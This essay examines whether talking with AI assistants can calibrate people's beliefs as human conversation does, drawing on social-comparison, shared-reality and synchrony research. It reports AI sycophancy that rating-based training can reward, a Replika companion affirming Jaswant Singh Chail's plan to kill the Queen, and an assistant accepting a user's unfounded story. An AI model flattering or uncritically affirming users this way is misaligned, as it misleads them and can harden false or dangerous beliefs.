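# Can conversations with AI provide the social calibration that human dialogue gives people?

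## What social calibration is and how conversation provides it

Social calibration is the adjustment of a person's beliefs, confidence and standards of conduct through other people's responses. It happens mostly in ordinary talk. Someone airs a suspicion about the neighbours, the listener looks doubtful, and the speaker then holds the suspicion a little less firmly, or wonders whether it was fair to voice it. Social psychologists have studied this process since the 1950s. It now raises a question about technology too, because many people take the same suspicions and grievances to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs run on large language models, which write replies using statistical patterns learned from a vast body of text.

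### Calibration and its three objects

Researchers who study forecasting use the word calibration for the match between how confident a person is and how often that person is right. Suppose someone holds ten claims, each with 80% confidence. If the person is well calibrated, about eight should be true. If only five are true, the person was overconfident by 30 percentage points, and if all ten are true, the person was underconfident by 20. A proper test needs many more than ten claims, because even a perfectly calibrated person would get exactly eight of ten right only about 30% of the time.

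Calibration is also different from knowledge. Someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but doesn't know how any particular toss will land. Calibration gives people a sense of how far to trust their own opinions, which matters most when they are about to act on them.

For example, an employee might return to their desk and find that four colleagues have gone to lunch without them. The employee is 95% confident that the colleagues did it on purpose, and that evening tells a friend or an AI assistant about it.

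The conversation can adjust at least three things. One is a belief about the world, here the belief that the colleagues acted deliberately. This belief is either true or false, but the employee may never find out which. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance finds out the next day whether it rained. People rarely learn each other's motives that way, so they can stay overconfident about them for years.

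Conversation also adjusts people's beliefs about what others find acceptable. For example, someone left out of an office lunch may wonder whether their colleagues would consider that a slight, and whether they would think a pointed message in the group chat was a reasonable response. These questions have factual answers too, which a survey of the office could supply. Norm calibration is how closely a person's beliefs about what others find acceptable match what those others actually find acceptable. A whole group can misjudge its own norms, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

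Of the three, the employee's view of their own conduct is probably the hardest to correct alone. Perhaps they turned down the last three invitations, or were curt in Monday's meeting. Some of this is on record, but some depends on how the behaviour looked to other people, which the employee cannot see.

People bring all of this to AI. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) sorts the subjective personal questions that users ask language models into categories that range from handing over beliefs and normative judgments to handing over decisions and actions.

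Adjusting beliefs through conversation does not guarantee accuracy. Suppose the friend starts out at 50% on whether the colleagues meant it, hears the whole story, and ends up at 95%, the same as the employee. If the colleagues had assumed that the employee was in a meeting, the conversation has misled the friend without correcting the employee, and it may have made the employee surer.

Feeling that you agree with someone is a poor guide to whether you do. *The experience and emergence of attitudinal consensus in conversations* (Koudenburg, Kutlaca and Kuppens, 2024) reports two conversation studies, with 268 people in total, that examined what made people feel they had reached consensus and what made their attitudes converge. In both studies, feeling in consensus depended on what people said, such as whether they disagreed openly, and on how smoothly the conversation flowed. The actual difference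 between the partners' attitudes predicted the feeling in only one study. Most features of the conversation were unrelated to convergence, and smooth flow brought attitudes closer in one context but drove them apart in another. So a pleasant, fluent conversation can leave two people believing they share a view when they do not, and neither measure assesses whether that view would be correct. The same risk may also apply to conversations with AI assistants, which are very fluent.

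### Social comparison and the mechanisms behind it

The American social psychologist Leon Festinger developed the modern form of the idea that people check their beliefs against one another. His 1950 paper on informal communication described how people establish that their beliefs are correct by comparing themselves with others. He extended the account to abilities in 1954 in *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes*, according to the National Academies' memoir *Leon Festinger*.

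Festinger proposed that people have a drive to know whether their opinions are right and what they are capable of, because errors about either can bring punishment and in some situations death. They prefer to use an objective test when there is one, and otherwise turn to other people. A runner has a stopwatch but still needs other people's times to know whether the result is any good. Someone who wants to know whether they can write poetry depends largely on what others think of the poems. The encyclopedia entry *Social Comparison* notes that Festinger considered a lack of objective criteria normal, so much of what people conclude about themselves is relative to whoever they happened to compare themselves with. Like the poet, the employee who missed lunch has no objective test, in this case for the colleagues' intentions, but can ask several people for their opinion.

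Festinger also held that people look for similar people to compare themselves with. This makes sense for abilities, since a club chess player learns little about their own skill by losing to a grandmaster. It is less reliable for opinions, because a friend who shares the employee's background, job and low opinion of the colleagues understands the situation better than a stranger would but is also more likely to share the employee's mistakes.

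The theory explains why people turn to others, but it is less specific about how conversation calibrates them. Later research suggests three possible mechanisms. The first is shared reality, the motivated experience of having the same inner state as someone else about a particular thing. Under certain conditions, it makes a belief feel true because another person holds it too. The second is synchrony, or coordination in time between two people's behaviour or brain activity, together with mutual adaptation, in which each speaker shifts towards the other's words and way of seeing the matter. These may bring two minds closer together as people talk. The third is corrective feedback, a response that signals to a person that a belief or an action is wrong, like the friend's remark that the employee never comes along when the colleagues do ask.

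Only corrective feedback is inherently tied to error. Shared reality and synchrony bring people together around a false belief as readily as around a true one.

### When human talk makes calibration worse

The best-known example of human conversation going wrong is group polarisation, in which the members of a group tend to leave a discussion with a more extreme version of the view they leaned towards beforehand. *What Happened on Deliberation Day* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment with 63 citizens of Colorado. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and separate groups from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives were more conservative.

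People seem to have really changed their minds rather than just performed for their neighbours. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that participants' anonymous statements of personal opinion also became more extreme after deliberation, and more alike within each group.

Opinions can become more extreme without becoming less accurate, and it is not obvious what accuracy would mean for affirmative action or civil unions. But global warming is partly a question of fact, and when two groups move apart on a factual question, at most one of them can be moving towards the right answer. Members of both groups had nonetheless talked the matter over with people who seemed sensible and found that they agreed, which ought to be a sign of success. The experiment had only 63 participants from two cities, so it does not establish how common this is, but it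 does show that conversation can make people less well calibrated.

Discussion does not always polarise a group. Sunstein (2000) notes that the groups convened by the political scientist James Fishkin did not polarise in any systematic way, and attributes this to their unusual setting, in which participants received materials on each issue with the competing claims of fact and value. The effect of a conversation appears to depend a good deal on what the people in it already have in common and what reaches them from outside it. An employee who complains about lunch to three other people with a grudge against the same colleagues is in a situation much like the one in Boulder. A fair comparison between AI and human conversation therefore has to use the friends people actually have, some of whom are too loyal to disagree with them.

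### How many people ask AI, and why its answers lean towards agreement

Surveys and usage data give different figures for personal advice-seeking, mainly because they count different things. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half used chatbots and one in ten used them for emotional support. Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. A poll by Elon University and The Washington Post, reported by Newsday, used a wider category of all personal, emotional or social queries, which included relationship advice, company when alone and entertainment. It found that 27% of Americans, and almost 40% of those under 50, used AI in these ways.

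The companies can count conversations instead of people. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026), citing a New York Times story of November 29, reports that the document puts requests for life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and found that roughly 6% sought personal guidance. It counted only conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do, and left out requests for information or general opinions. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, or less than 1% of all Claude conversations, compared with something like 7% for ChatGPT. The two companies have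 different users and used different definitions, so it would be unwise to read much into the gap.

Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues examined 68,000 prompts from public collections and found that people's use of language models as authorities on subjective personal questions rose between 2023 and 2026, with younger users doing it more. They also analysed 140,000 prompts that 52 volunteers donated from their own histories. The volunteers were often unaware of how much they used AI this way, and were unhappy about it when they saw the analysis. If that is typical, surveys based on self-reports will tend to underestimate this use.

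Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports a UK poll released in October 2026 by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank. Of the adults who had consulted AI about their relationships or other personal matters, more than half rated its help above that of friends or family. These ratings don't establish that the advice was good. Guyot (2026), in *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge their assistants can inflame a quarrel by giving advice that is too categorical.

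The way developers train these systems may be part of the explanation. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. It can then continue almost any passage, but it is not yet a useful assistant. In a common second stage, developers show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. From many such choices they fit a reward model, a second program that gives each reply a score *r*. In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A scores one point higher. The developers then adjust the language model to write replies that score highly.

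This formula records which replies people preferred when they compared them, not whether the replies were true or served the user's interests a month later. If raters prefer correct answers, training pushes towards correctness, and this often works on questions with checkable answers. If they also mildly prefer hearing that they were right, training pushes towards that too. When the employee asks whether the colleagues were being cruel, the highest-scoring reply may be to agree that they were.

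There is evidence that people prefer affirming replies. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied social sycophancy, an AI system's excessive affirmation of a user's actions, perspective or self-image, which goes beyond agreement with factual claims. In their experiments, people discussed interpersonal conflicts and received either affirming or disapproving replies. Those who received affirming replies rated them roughly 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to return with similar questions. The experiments did not include a neutral reply, so they show that people prefer being told they were right to being told they were wrong, but not whether they prefer affirmation to a reply that doesn't take sides. Even so, developers who optimise for ratings have an incentive to make their systems affirm users.

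Training choices can strengthen or weaken a model's tendency to agree with users. Anthropic built artificial relationship scenarios from situations in which pressure from users had led its models to flatter them. The model wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of it graded them against a written statement of how the model should behave. The next version was sycophantic about half as often on relationship questions, though Anthropic notes that it changed many other things at the same time and cannot attribute the drop to the new training data in particular. A measurement of one model may therefore not hold for its successor.

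### The argument, and what would refute it

Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius (2026), in *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction*, describe a worry that a flattering AI companion might relieve loneliness too well, so that people withdraw from their communities and stop seeking, or start dismissing, other people's feedback. Applied to calibration, the worry becomes an argument in four steps:

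1. Other people's responses help to keep us calibrated.
2. They do so through shared reality, synchrony and mutual adaptation, and corrective feedback.
3. Conversation with AI lacks these mechanisms or distorts them.
4. So replacing human conversation with AI conversation erodes calibration.

If premise 1 means that talking always helps, group polarisation refutes it. The premise has to mean that talking helps on balance, which researchers could test. They could ask people how confident they are on questions with known answers, then have half discuss the questions with the sort of people they normally talk to and the other half think again alone. If the people who talked were no better calibrated than those who thought alone, and no more accurate about what others accept or about their own conduct, premise 1 would be false and the rest of the argument would have little support.

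Premise 2 could be false even if conversation does improve calibration, because conversation also conveys facts. The friend may know, for example, that the four colleagues were meeting a client. If an anonymous note with the same facts improved people's calibration as much as an hour's conversation did, then shared reality, synchrony and disapproval would be adding nothing, and an assistant could provide the same benefit by supplying the facts.

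The most direct evidence against premise 3 would be that AI conversations make people more accurate, or that assistants push back about as often and as effectively as human listeners do. The answer may differ between mechanisms. An assistant has only the employee's account and has never met the colleagues, which limits what it can correct, but the same is true of a friend from another company.

The three premises are not enough to support the conclusion. If people can stay calibrated in other ways, such as through plain information, they may not need the three mechanisms. The conclusion also matters in practice only if displacement occurs, meaning that time spent talking with AI replaces time spent talking with people. Some reports suggest that it does. Cheng, Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which nearly a third of US teenagers said that they talked to an AI instead of humans for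 "serious conversations". If heavy users of AI still talk with other people as much as before, the conclusion would rarely apply. Evidence that people who do make the switch stay as well calibrated as they were would refute it.

The effect of talking to an AI also depends on what it replaces. Campos-Castillo and colleagues draw on the sociological theory of resource substitution, which holds that people gain more from a resource when they have fewer alternatives to it. They use it to explain why adolescents in the remote Arctic valued a chatbot "built like a friend". They also use it to explain why, in a survey of sexual and gender minority youth, transgender and nonbinary young people were more likely than their cisgender peers to have talked with a chatbot as a friend. Some of Claude's users said that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. For people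 in that position, the alternative may be no conversation at all, so even an imperfect assistant could improve their calibration. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. The others may have had nobody to ask, or may have sought support without mentioning it, and the transcripts don't show whom they would have turned to instead.

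## Shared reality: when another person's agreement makes a belief feel true

Suppose the employee who missed lunch tells a friend about it, and the friend says the colleagues obviously left on purpose. The friend wasn't there and has no new facts, but the employee may now treat what was only a suspicion as something that happened. Social psychologists explain this kind of change through shared reality.

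### Four conditions

*Shared Reality* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine, 2009) lists four conditions for a shared reality. The first is that people must perceive that they have an inner state in common, such as a belief, a feeling or a judgment. Matching behaviour isn't enough. In the paper's example, a teenage boy spends an evening copying his sister's every gesture, including the way she nods along to her favourite song. She concludes that he is making fun of her, not that he loves the song too.

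The inner state must also be about something, such as a person, a film or a political issue. Two people who are both gloomy for no reason they can name don't share a reality, because their mood isn't about anything. The employee and the friend share a reality about the colleagues only if both have formed a view of them.

Shared reality also requires that people arrive at the common view because they want to understand the target or feel close to the other person. Someone who adopts the boss's opinion of a new hire to win a promotion has not formed a shared reality with the boss.

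Finally, people have to feel that they have connected with the other person's inner state, so two strangers who hold the same opinion without knowing about each other don't have a shared reality. The feeling of connection can be mistaken. Echterhoff and colleagues imagine a newcomer to a research lab who finds the established members arrogant and notices another newcomer looking tense at a meeting. The first newcomer takes the tension for agreement and so has a shared reality, even though the second idolises the established members and is nervous around them. The shared reality lasts until the second newcomer reveals how they really feel.

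"Reality" here means what feels real to someone. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that people can even prefer less accurate knowledge if it gives them a stronger sense of knowing what is real.

Shared reality is easy to confuse with common ground and empathy. Common ground is what two speakers know, and know that they both know, at a given point in a conversation. A scientist and a politician can both know that "IRB" means an institutional review board, which checks the ethics of research, while the scientist thinks these boards delay good work and the politician thinks they prevent abuses. They have common ground about the boards but no shared reality. Empathy doesn't require shared reality either. The friend can be sad that the employee is hurt without believing that the colleagues did anything wrong, and can comfort the employee without endorsing the employee's account of events.

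An outsider could check whether two people's opinions agree, but the conversation studies by Koudenburg and colleagues have already shown that people's feeling of consensus can differ from their actual agreement. Knowing what someone thinks is also different from sharing it. I can know that Thomas considers a new colleague nice and still leave open whether he's right, but if I share his view, I experience it as the truth about the colleague.

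### Why people want it

Echterhoff and colleagues single out two motives. The epistemic motive is the wish to understand the world and establish what is real, and it grows stronger when the facts are ambiguous. The relational motive is the wish to feel connected to other people. Their example of someone who could satisfy neither motive is the explorer Richard Byrd, who spent six months alone at an Antarctic weather station and suffered severe depression and hallucinations.

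Office gossip can satisfy both motives at once. Suppose a new colleague talks a lot, which could mean they are sociable or boastful. The rest of the team agree on boastful, and now feel more certain about the newcomer and closer to one another. Agreeing on sociable would have brought the same benefits, because neither depends on what the newcomer is actually like.

The relational motive is the more worrying of the two for calibration, because it gives people a reason to agree that is unrelated to evidence. Echterhoff and colleagues review experiments on this motive by Sinclair, Hardin and colleagues. People's views of themselves and of social groups, including stereotypes of African Americans, moved further towards a partner's apparent views when they had more reason to want a good relationship with that partner.

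### The saying-is-believing experiment

The best-known evidence for shared reality comes from a procedure that Higgins and Rholes introduced in 1978. Participants, usually students, read a short essay about another student, named Michael in one version. Every passage is ambiguous. For instance, Michael has little contact with people outside business and feels no need to rely on anyone, which a reader could call independent or aloof.

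The participant must then describe Michael, without naming him, to another volunteer who knows him and has to pick him out from several candidates. The experimenter mentions in passing that this volunteer likes Michael, or dislikes him. Participants tend to describe Michael favourably if they think the volunteer likes him, and unfavourably if they think the volunteer dislikes him. Researchers call this audience tuning.

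Between ten minutes and several weeks later, the experimenter asks participants to write down the original essay as accurately as they can. By then they have come to believe what they said, and their memory of the essay leans the same way as their message did. Someone who called Michael aloof to please a listener who disliked him now remembers reading about a rather cold person, although everyone read the same words.

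They could reasonably let the listener's attitude influence their opinion of Michael, since the listener knows him. But that attitude is no evidence about what the essay said, so the slant in their memory is an error.

The effect doesn't depend on the speaker and listener being in the same room, which matters for a comparison with chatbots. Yin and Liu (2025), in *The Influence of Communication Modality on the "Saying-Is-Believing" Effect*, had 70 Chinese students describe one person by typing and another face to face. The listener was always a member of the research team posing as a participant. Coders rated how favourable each student's later recall was, from −5 to +5. When the listener disliked the person, recall was 2.1 points from neutral after typing and 0.8 after speaking. When the listener liked the person, the figures were 1.8 after typing and 3.2 after speaking.

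Yin and Liu suggest that being unseen makes people less restrained, which amplifies negative attitudes. But their figures also fit a simpler description, that people remembered others less favourably after typing than after speaking, whatever the listener thought. The students spoke to someone sitting half a metre away and expected that they would rate each other afterwards, so they may just have been more polite. Either way, typed messages were enough to change what people remembered.

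### When the effect disappears

Saying does not always become believing, and the exceptions show what drives the effect. Higgins and Rholes found no slant in memory among participants who knew the listener's attitude and expected to write a message but never wrote one, so hearing one stranger's opinion was not enough to change what they remembered. In a later experiment, a group of three listeners with the same attitude did shift participants' memory without any message. Participants also trusted the group's judgment more than a single listener's.

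Writing a slanted message is not enough to slant memory either. In two experiments, participants wrote their messages and then learned whether the listener had identified the person described. Their memory was slanted only when the listener had succeeded. The feedback came after the writing, so it could not have affected the messages. This result counts against the idea that people simply remember whatever they rehearsed. It also counts against an explanation based on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's own standards. People who had distorted a description to no purpose should have had more to justify, yet their memory shifted less.

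Whether slanting a message also slanted the speaker's memory depended largely on the motive. Some participants were paid to match the listener's attitude, some had to entertain the listener with an exaggerated portrait, and some were told outright to take the attitude into account. None of these groups showed the usual slant in memory, even though those writing for money or amusement slanted their messages more than usual. German students slanted their messages as much for a Turkish listener as for a German one, but only the German listener affected their memory. Participants who described an employee to a company board member or a student temp also slanted the description for both, but only the temp affected their memory, although the board member plainly knew more about assessing staff. The board member's expertise did not make participants want to share his or her view. Across several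 of these experiments, the best predictor of the effect on memory was how much participants trusted the listener's view.

Kopietz and colleagues measured how certain people were of their own view of the target after writing. Participants who wrote under the usual conditions were more certain than those who wrote for an ulterior purpose, and their memory was more slanted, though they had learned nothing more about the target. There is no obvious reason why they should have been more accurate as well. If they were not, the experience of sharing a view left them less well calibrated.

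### Agreement with a view the speaker already holds

In these experiments, the speaker knows the listener's attitude in advance and adapts to it. The employee, by contrast, already has a view and wants to know whether anyone else shares it. Psychologists call a partner's confirmation of such a view social verification.

Masi, Lamers and Echterhoff (2026), in *If you agree with me, it must be true*, tested the effects of shared reality in four online experiments with more than 1,300 people. Participants chose between pairs of similarly qualified applicants for a management job. After each choice they saw what a partner, called Mike in the first three experiments, had chosen. Mike was a computer program that the researchers presented as a person. He agreed with half the participants on four of the five choices, and with the other half on only one. Participants later had to assign traits quickly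 to photographs of the applicants.

Mike's agreement greatly affected how participants felt about him. In the first experiment, participants he agreed with rated their shared reality with him at 5.7 on a seven-point scale, while those he disagreed with rated it at 2.6. The participants he agreed with also trusted his opinion more, at 5.6 compared with 3.4. Across the first three experiments, the difference in felt shared reality was about three standard deviations, which is very rare in psychology.

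The effect on participants' impressions of the applicants was much smaller, about a third of a standard deviation. In the first experiment, participants whose partner agreed with them gave the positive trait 84% of the time to applicants they had chosen and 76% of the time to applicants they had rejected. Participants whose partner disagreed gave it to both about 78% of the time. So agreement went with a sharper division between chosen and rejected applicants, even though the researchers had picked profiles and faces that gave little reason to prefer anyone. In the third experiment, this pattern appeared only for traits relevant to the job, such as competence, and not for traits such as sentimentality.

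The results of the fourth experiment were less clear. The effects on impressions that Masi and colleagues had predicted in advance were not statistically significant, though an exploratory analysis, closer to the one they had used before, found a small effect. In all the experiments, every participant met with either mostly agreement or mostly disagreement. Without a group who heard nothing from Mike, it is hard to say how much agreement strengthened people's impressions and how much disagreement weakened them. This matters for calibration because, if the results come from disagreement weakening impressions, the danger of an agreeable listener is mainly that they don't prompt people to doubt their beliefs.

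Most people's sense of sharing a world with a friend extends beyond one topic. In *Merged Minds*, Rossignac-Milon, Bolger and colleagues (2021) call this generalised shared reality: the sense of sharing thoughts, feelings and beliefs with a particular person about the world in general. In four of their nine studies, they measured it as a lasting feature of close relationships. In three others, they measured it day by day, with statements such as "We often anticipate what the other is about to say". In the last two, they looked for signs of it in conversations about ordinary objects, counting how often people said they had just been thinking the same thing, agreed out loud, said the same thing at once or finished each other's ideas. In one of these two studies, they also challenged couples' belief that they experienced sights, sounds and other sensations alike, to test whether couples with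 a strong shared reality would work to restore it.

Rossignac-Milon and colleagues expected this broader experience to go with closeness and greater certainty about one's own perceptions. In writing, a chatbot can easily produce most of the signs they coded. It can say it agrees and continue the user's line of thought, though in a typed exchange it can't blurt out the same words at the same moment. An assistant that stores details of past conversations could also keep this up across many subjects, which a stranger cannot do.

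### Can an AI listener meet the four conditions?

The employee could tell the same story to an AI assistant instead of the friend. Of the four conditions, aboutness is the easiest for the assistant to meet. Its reply refers to the four colleagues and the lunch, and the employee will normally assume it is about the same people and event. Like a friend from another company, the assistant knows the colleagues only from the employee's account, though the friend also knows how the employee tends to describe people.

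Conversations with AI can also involve the right motives, because only the user's motives matter. Yin and Liu note that the great majority of saying-is-believing experiments used a fictional listener, who had no motives. An employee who asks an assistant what the colleagues meant is uncertain and wants an answer, which is the epistemic motive. The relational motive probably varies more. Someone who treats the assistant as a reference work may be like the participants who wrote to the board member, and someone who chats with it every evening may be more like those who wrote to the temp. People who tailor a prompt only to get a usable result resemble the participants who slanted their messages for money, so the theory would predict no lasting effect on what they believe.

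The harder conditions are perceiving a common inner state and feeling that one has connected with it. Whether language models have inner states is an open question, but the theory does not require an answer. The tense newcomer in the lab did not hold the opinion that the other newcomer imagined sharing with her. Mike had no opinion of the applicants, and neither did the fictional listeners of the past five decades. The evidence for shared reality comes largely from people connecting with minds that weren't there, so perceiving an inner state is enough to produce the experience.

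Those participants did believe they were dealing with a person. Most users of an AI assistant know they are not. Some may believe it has opinions anyway. Others may be sure it has none and yet respond in the moment as though it did, much as people do with characters in a novel. Those who see its agreement as only a reflection of their own words are in the position of the sister whose brother copied her nodding, and should feel no shared reality. We can't tell from the theory how common each of these responses is.

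Apart from the feeling, whether the inner state is real may still matter for whether agreement is evidence. A friend who has thought about the colleagues and reached a separate judgment offers some evidence about them, while Mike's scripted agreement offered none about the applicants. That difference doesn't depend on consciousness, since a thermometer gives information about the temperature without feeling anything.

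### Liking an AI that resembles oneself

*Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments relevant to the feeling of connection. Participants had a typed conversation with each of two versions of a language model, knowing throughout that they were talking to an AI. They then rated six statements about each version, such as "I felt that we are similar" and "I felt that they understood me". The average rating was the affiliation score, which ranged from −2 to +2.

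In the first experiment, with 89 people in the analysis, one version of GPT-4 wrote like an anxious person and the other like a calm one. People preferred the calm version overall, but the more anxious they were, the more they liked the anxious one (a correlation of 0.30). In the second experiment, with 97 people, the more extroverted people were, the more they liked a version that wrote like an extrovert (a correlation of 0.28). Introverts showed no such preference for the introverted version.

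In the third experiment, 100 people filled in a personality questionnaire and then had two conversations with GPT-4.1. The researchers instructed the model to write like someone with the participant's own profile in one conversation and like someone with the opposite profile in the other. Participants scored the matching version a little over half a standard deviation higher, and 64% preferred it.

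Similarity may not fully explain why people preferred the mirror version, which also wrote more positive messages and fewer negative ones than its opposite. People who scored high on agreeableness preferred it most strongly, but their opposite version was disagreeable, which most people would like less anyway. The first experiment partly counters this objection, because anxious participants warmed to the version that sounded more negative.

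Another difficulty is that participants in the first two experiments, and apparently the third, were told that the purpose was to find out whether they would get along with the AI if it were a real person. This invited them to imagine a person and then rate what they imagined. It is still interesting that they did this so readily and that their ratings followed their own personalities, but the experiments don't show how they would have felt without the invitation.

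Affiliation also differs from shared reality. Castiello and colleagues matched the AI to people's traits, not to their views on any particular subject, and two anxious people can disagree about whether the coworkers meant any harm. The researchers also did not ask whether anybody became surer of a belief. The experiments do suggest that people can feel understood even when they know they are talking to an AI, and this feeling is a large part of what the theory requires. In two of the three experiments, the tone of people's messages also changed with the tone of the AI's. This looks a little like the first half of the saying-is-believing effect, in which people adjust what they say to suit the listener. The second half is a change in what they remember or believe afterwards, which the researchers did not measure.

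### Osler's argument and the Chail case

In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), the philosopher Lucy Osler argues that these feelings of connection can have serious consequences. She starts from the theory of distributed cognition, according to which thinking and remembering can extend over a person and the tools or people they rely on. The standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps a museum's address in a notebook and consults it as others consult their memory. A chatbot can serve as this kind of notebook, but it also answers, and Osler thinks that people experience it as a "quasi-Other" even when they are quite sure that it isn't conscious.

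On this view, a chatbot stores and develops a person's ideas and also gives the person the sense that someone else accepts them, and these two roles reinforce each other. People routinely check their beliefs against other people's. Osler describes hearing a ringing noise and asking a partner whether they hear it too, to find out whether it comes from the room or from tinnitus. A chatbot can't hear the room. It usually builds on the user's account, so it can seem to confirm a version of events that it has only taken from the user. Osler reports that when Claude was asked how to recover an inheritance that the user's mother was hiding in a Swiss vault, it accepted the vault as fact and suggested hiring a lawyer.

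Osler's main case is Jaswant Singh Chail. On Christmas Day 2021, police caught Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, and he told an officer he had come to kill the Queen. In the weeks before, he had discussed the plan with "Sarai", a companion he had created in the chatbot app Replika. Chail believed he was an assassin of the Sith, the villains of the *Star Wars* films. According to Osler, who draws on the court's judgment, Sarai replied to the plan with "That's very wise" and told him he was well trained. When he asked whether Sarai still loved him knowing that he was an assassin, it replied "Absolutely I do". He was sentenced to a total of nine years in custody and a further five on licence, according to the legal blog obiterj (2023).

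The exchanges fit the theory of shared reality closely. They had a definite target, Chail's identity and his plan. He looked to Sarai for reassurance and affection, which correspond to the epistemic and relational motives. His question about love makes sense only if he felt that someone was there to answer it. Osler adds that people with psychosis often feel cut off from the world others share, so a companion who seems to share theirs may be especially welcome.

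Osler points out that people with delusions often do not act on them, and suggests that Sarai may have helped turn Chail's belief into action by making it feel shared. Osler rightly calls this speculative, because we do not know what Chail would have done without the app. He might have found encouragement elsewhere, or needed none. His diagnosis was also disputed. The BBC (2023) reported that a psychiatrist for the prosecution saw no fundamental break with reality and called his actions carefully planned, while a psychiatrist who had treated him thought his relationship with Sarai was highly relevant to a diagnosis of psychosis.

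Human company can also sustain a delusion, and Osler mentions cults and conspiracy groups. But someone has to find such a group and win its acceptance, whereas a companion app is available at once. This difference in effort probably matters most for people who have nobody else to ask. This doesn't mean that every chatbot will go along with every belief. Replika in 2021 was a companion app that predated ChatGPT, and how much an assistant agrees depends on how its developers have trained it.

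But Osler expects part of the problem to remain even with better training, because a chatbot has so little to check a personal story against. A developer can correct a model's mistakes about history more easily than it can supply missing facts about a user's mother. Osler's milder examples are people who come to see themselves as the wronged partner in a break-up or the only rational person in a family argument. These cases are much more like the employee who missed lunch than like Chail, and are presumably far more common.

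A single criminal case cannot settle whether agreement from a known AI makes beliefs feel true, but a small change to the experiments by Masi and colleagues could test it. Researchers could keep the scripted partner and the pattern of agreement, but tell half the participants that Mike is a person and the other half that Mike is an AI. They would then measure felt shared reality and the change in people's impressions and confidence, whereas most experiments that vary the label on a reply in this way are about persuasion or empathy. The saying-is-believing procedure would also work, with an AI that has supposedly formed a good or bad opinion of Michael.

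None of the experiments described above made that comparison. If the AI label removed both the feeling and the change in belief, that would mean people need to think a person is agreeing with them, and clear reminders that an assistant is an AI would protect users. If the label reduced the feeling but people's beliefs hardened just as much, reminders would do little good, and users would also be poor judges of how much the assistant had influenced them. This second outcome is a serious possibility because Masi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between felt shared reality and firmer impressions (0.17 across their first three experiments).

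## Synchrony and mutual adaptation between speakers

Shared reality is a feeling, so researchers learn about it mainly by asking people. Conversation also has effects that an observer can record. As the employee and the friend discuss the missed lunch, they may start nodding in time with each other and borrowing each other's words, and their brains may respond to the story in similar ways. People call all of this being "in sync", but researchers measure each effect separately, and a pair can score high on one measure and low on another.

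### How researchers measure it

To measure behavioural synchrony, researchers film two people, turn each person's movements into a series of numbers, and check whether the two series rise and fall together, allowing for a short delay. They then make fake pairs by combining recordings of people who never spoke to each other. If the fake pairs score as high as the real ones, the coordination comes from the situation rather than the partner.

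Two people's brain activity can be similar even if they have never met. Researchers measure this by showing two people the same film on separate occasions and correlating the activity in the same brain region over the length of the film. They use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen where brain cells are active. The neuroscientist Emily Falk explains in *Good Conversations Don’t Require Everybody to Agree, Neuroscience Shows* (Scientific American) that people who interpret a story in the same way tend to show more similar activity than people who started with different background information.

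To study a conversation as it happens, researchers scan both people's brains at once, which they call hyperscanning. *The promises and pitfalls of functional magnetic resonance imaging hyperscanning* describes the typical setup, in which each person has a separate scanner and they interact through an audio link, a video feed or a shared screen. In the first such study, according to the review *Interpersonal Coordination*, one person saw a colour and the other had to judge whether the colour on their own screen matched it. Other teams use caps that record electrical activity (EEG) or shine near-infrared light through the skull (fNIRS), so people can sit face to face.

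Accommodation is the movement of one speaker's language towards the other's. Researchers can measure it from a transcript alone, by calculating how much the language of neighbouring turns overlaps or checking whether a speaker uses a type of word more often just after the partner has used it. It is therefore the easiest of these measures to apply to AI, which produces text but has no body or brain.

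### Discussing ambiguous films

In *Consensus-building conversation leads to neural alignment*, Sievers, Welker and colleagues (2024) tested whether talking changes how people's brains respond afterwards. They showed 49 business students in an fMRI scanner five clips from films such as *The Master* and *Sexy Beast* with the sound off. Without dialogue, it was hard to tell what was going on between the characters. The students answered a survey about what they thought was happening. Most then met in nine groups of three to six, with up to 15 minutes per clip to agree on an interpretation, while nine students did not discuss the clips. Everyone later watched the clips again in the scanner, followed by five new scenes from the same films.

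Nearly all the students who discussed the clips agreed with their group's conclusions. Their survey answers moved closer to their own group's than to other groups', so each group had its own version of events. Their brain activity while watching also became more alike, both in areas that process sight and sound and in areas researchers associate with attention and following a story. Among the students who hadn't talked, brain activity mostly became less alike.

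Members of the same group also responded more similarly to the new scenes, which nobody had discussed, than members of different groups did. This matters for calibration because it suggests that a conversation can shape how people interpret later events as well as the ones they talked about. If the friend convinces the employee that the colleagues are cliquish, the employee may also see cliquishness in next week's meeting.

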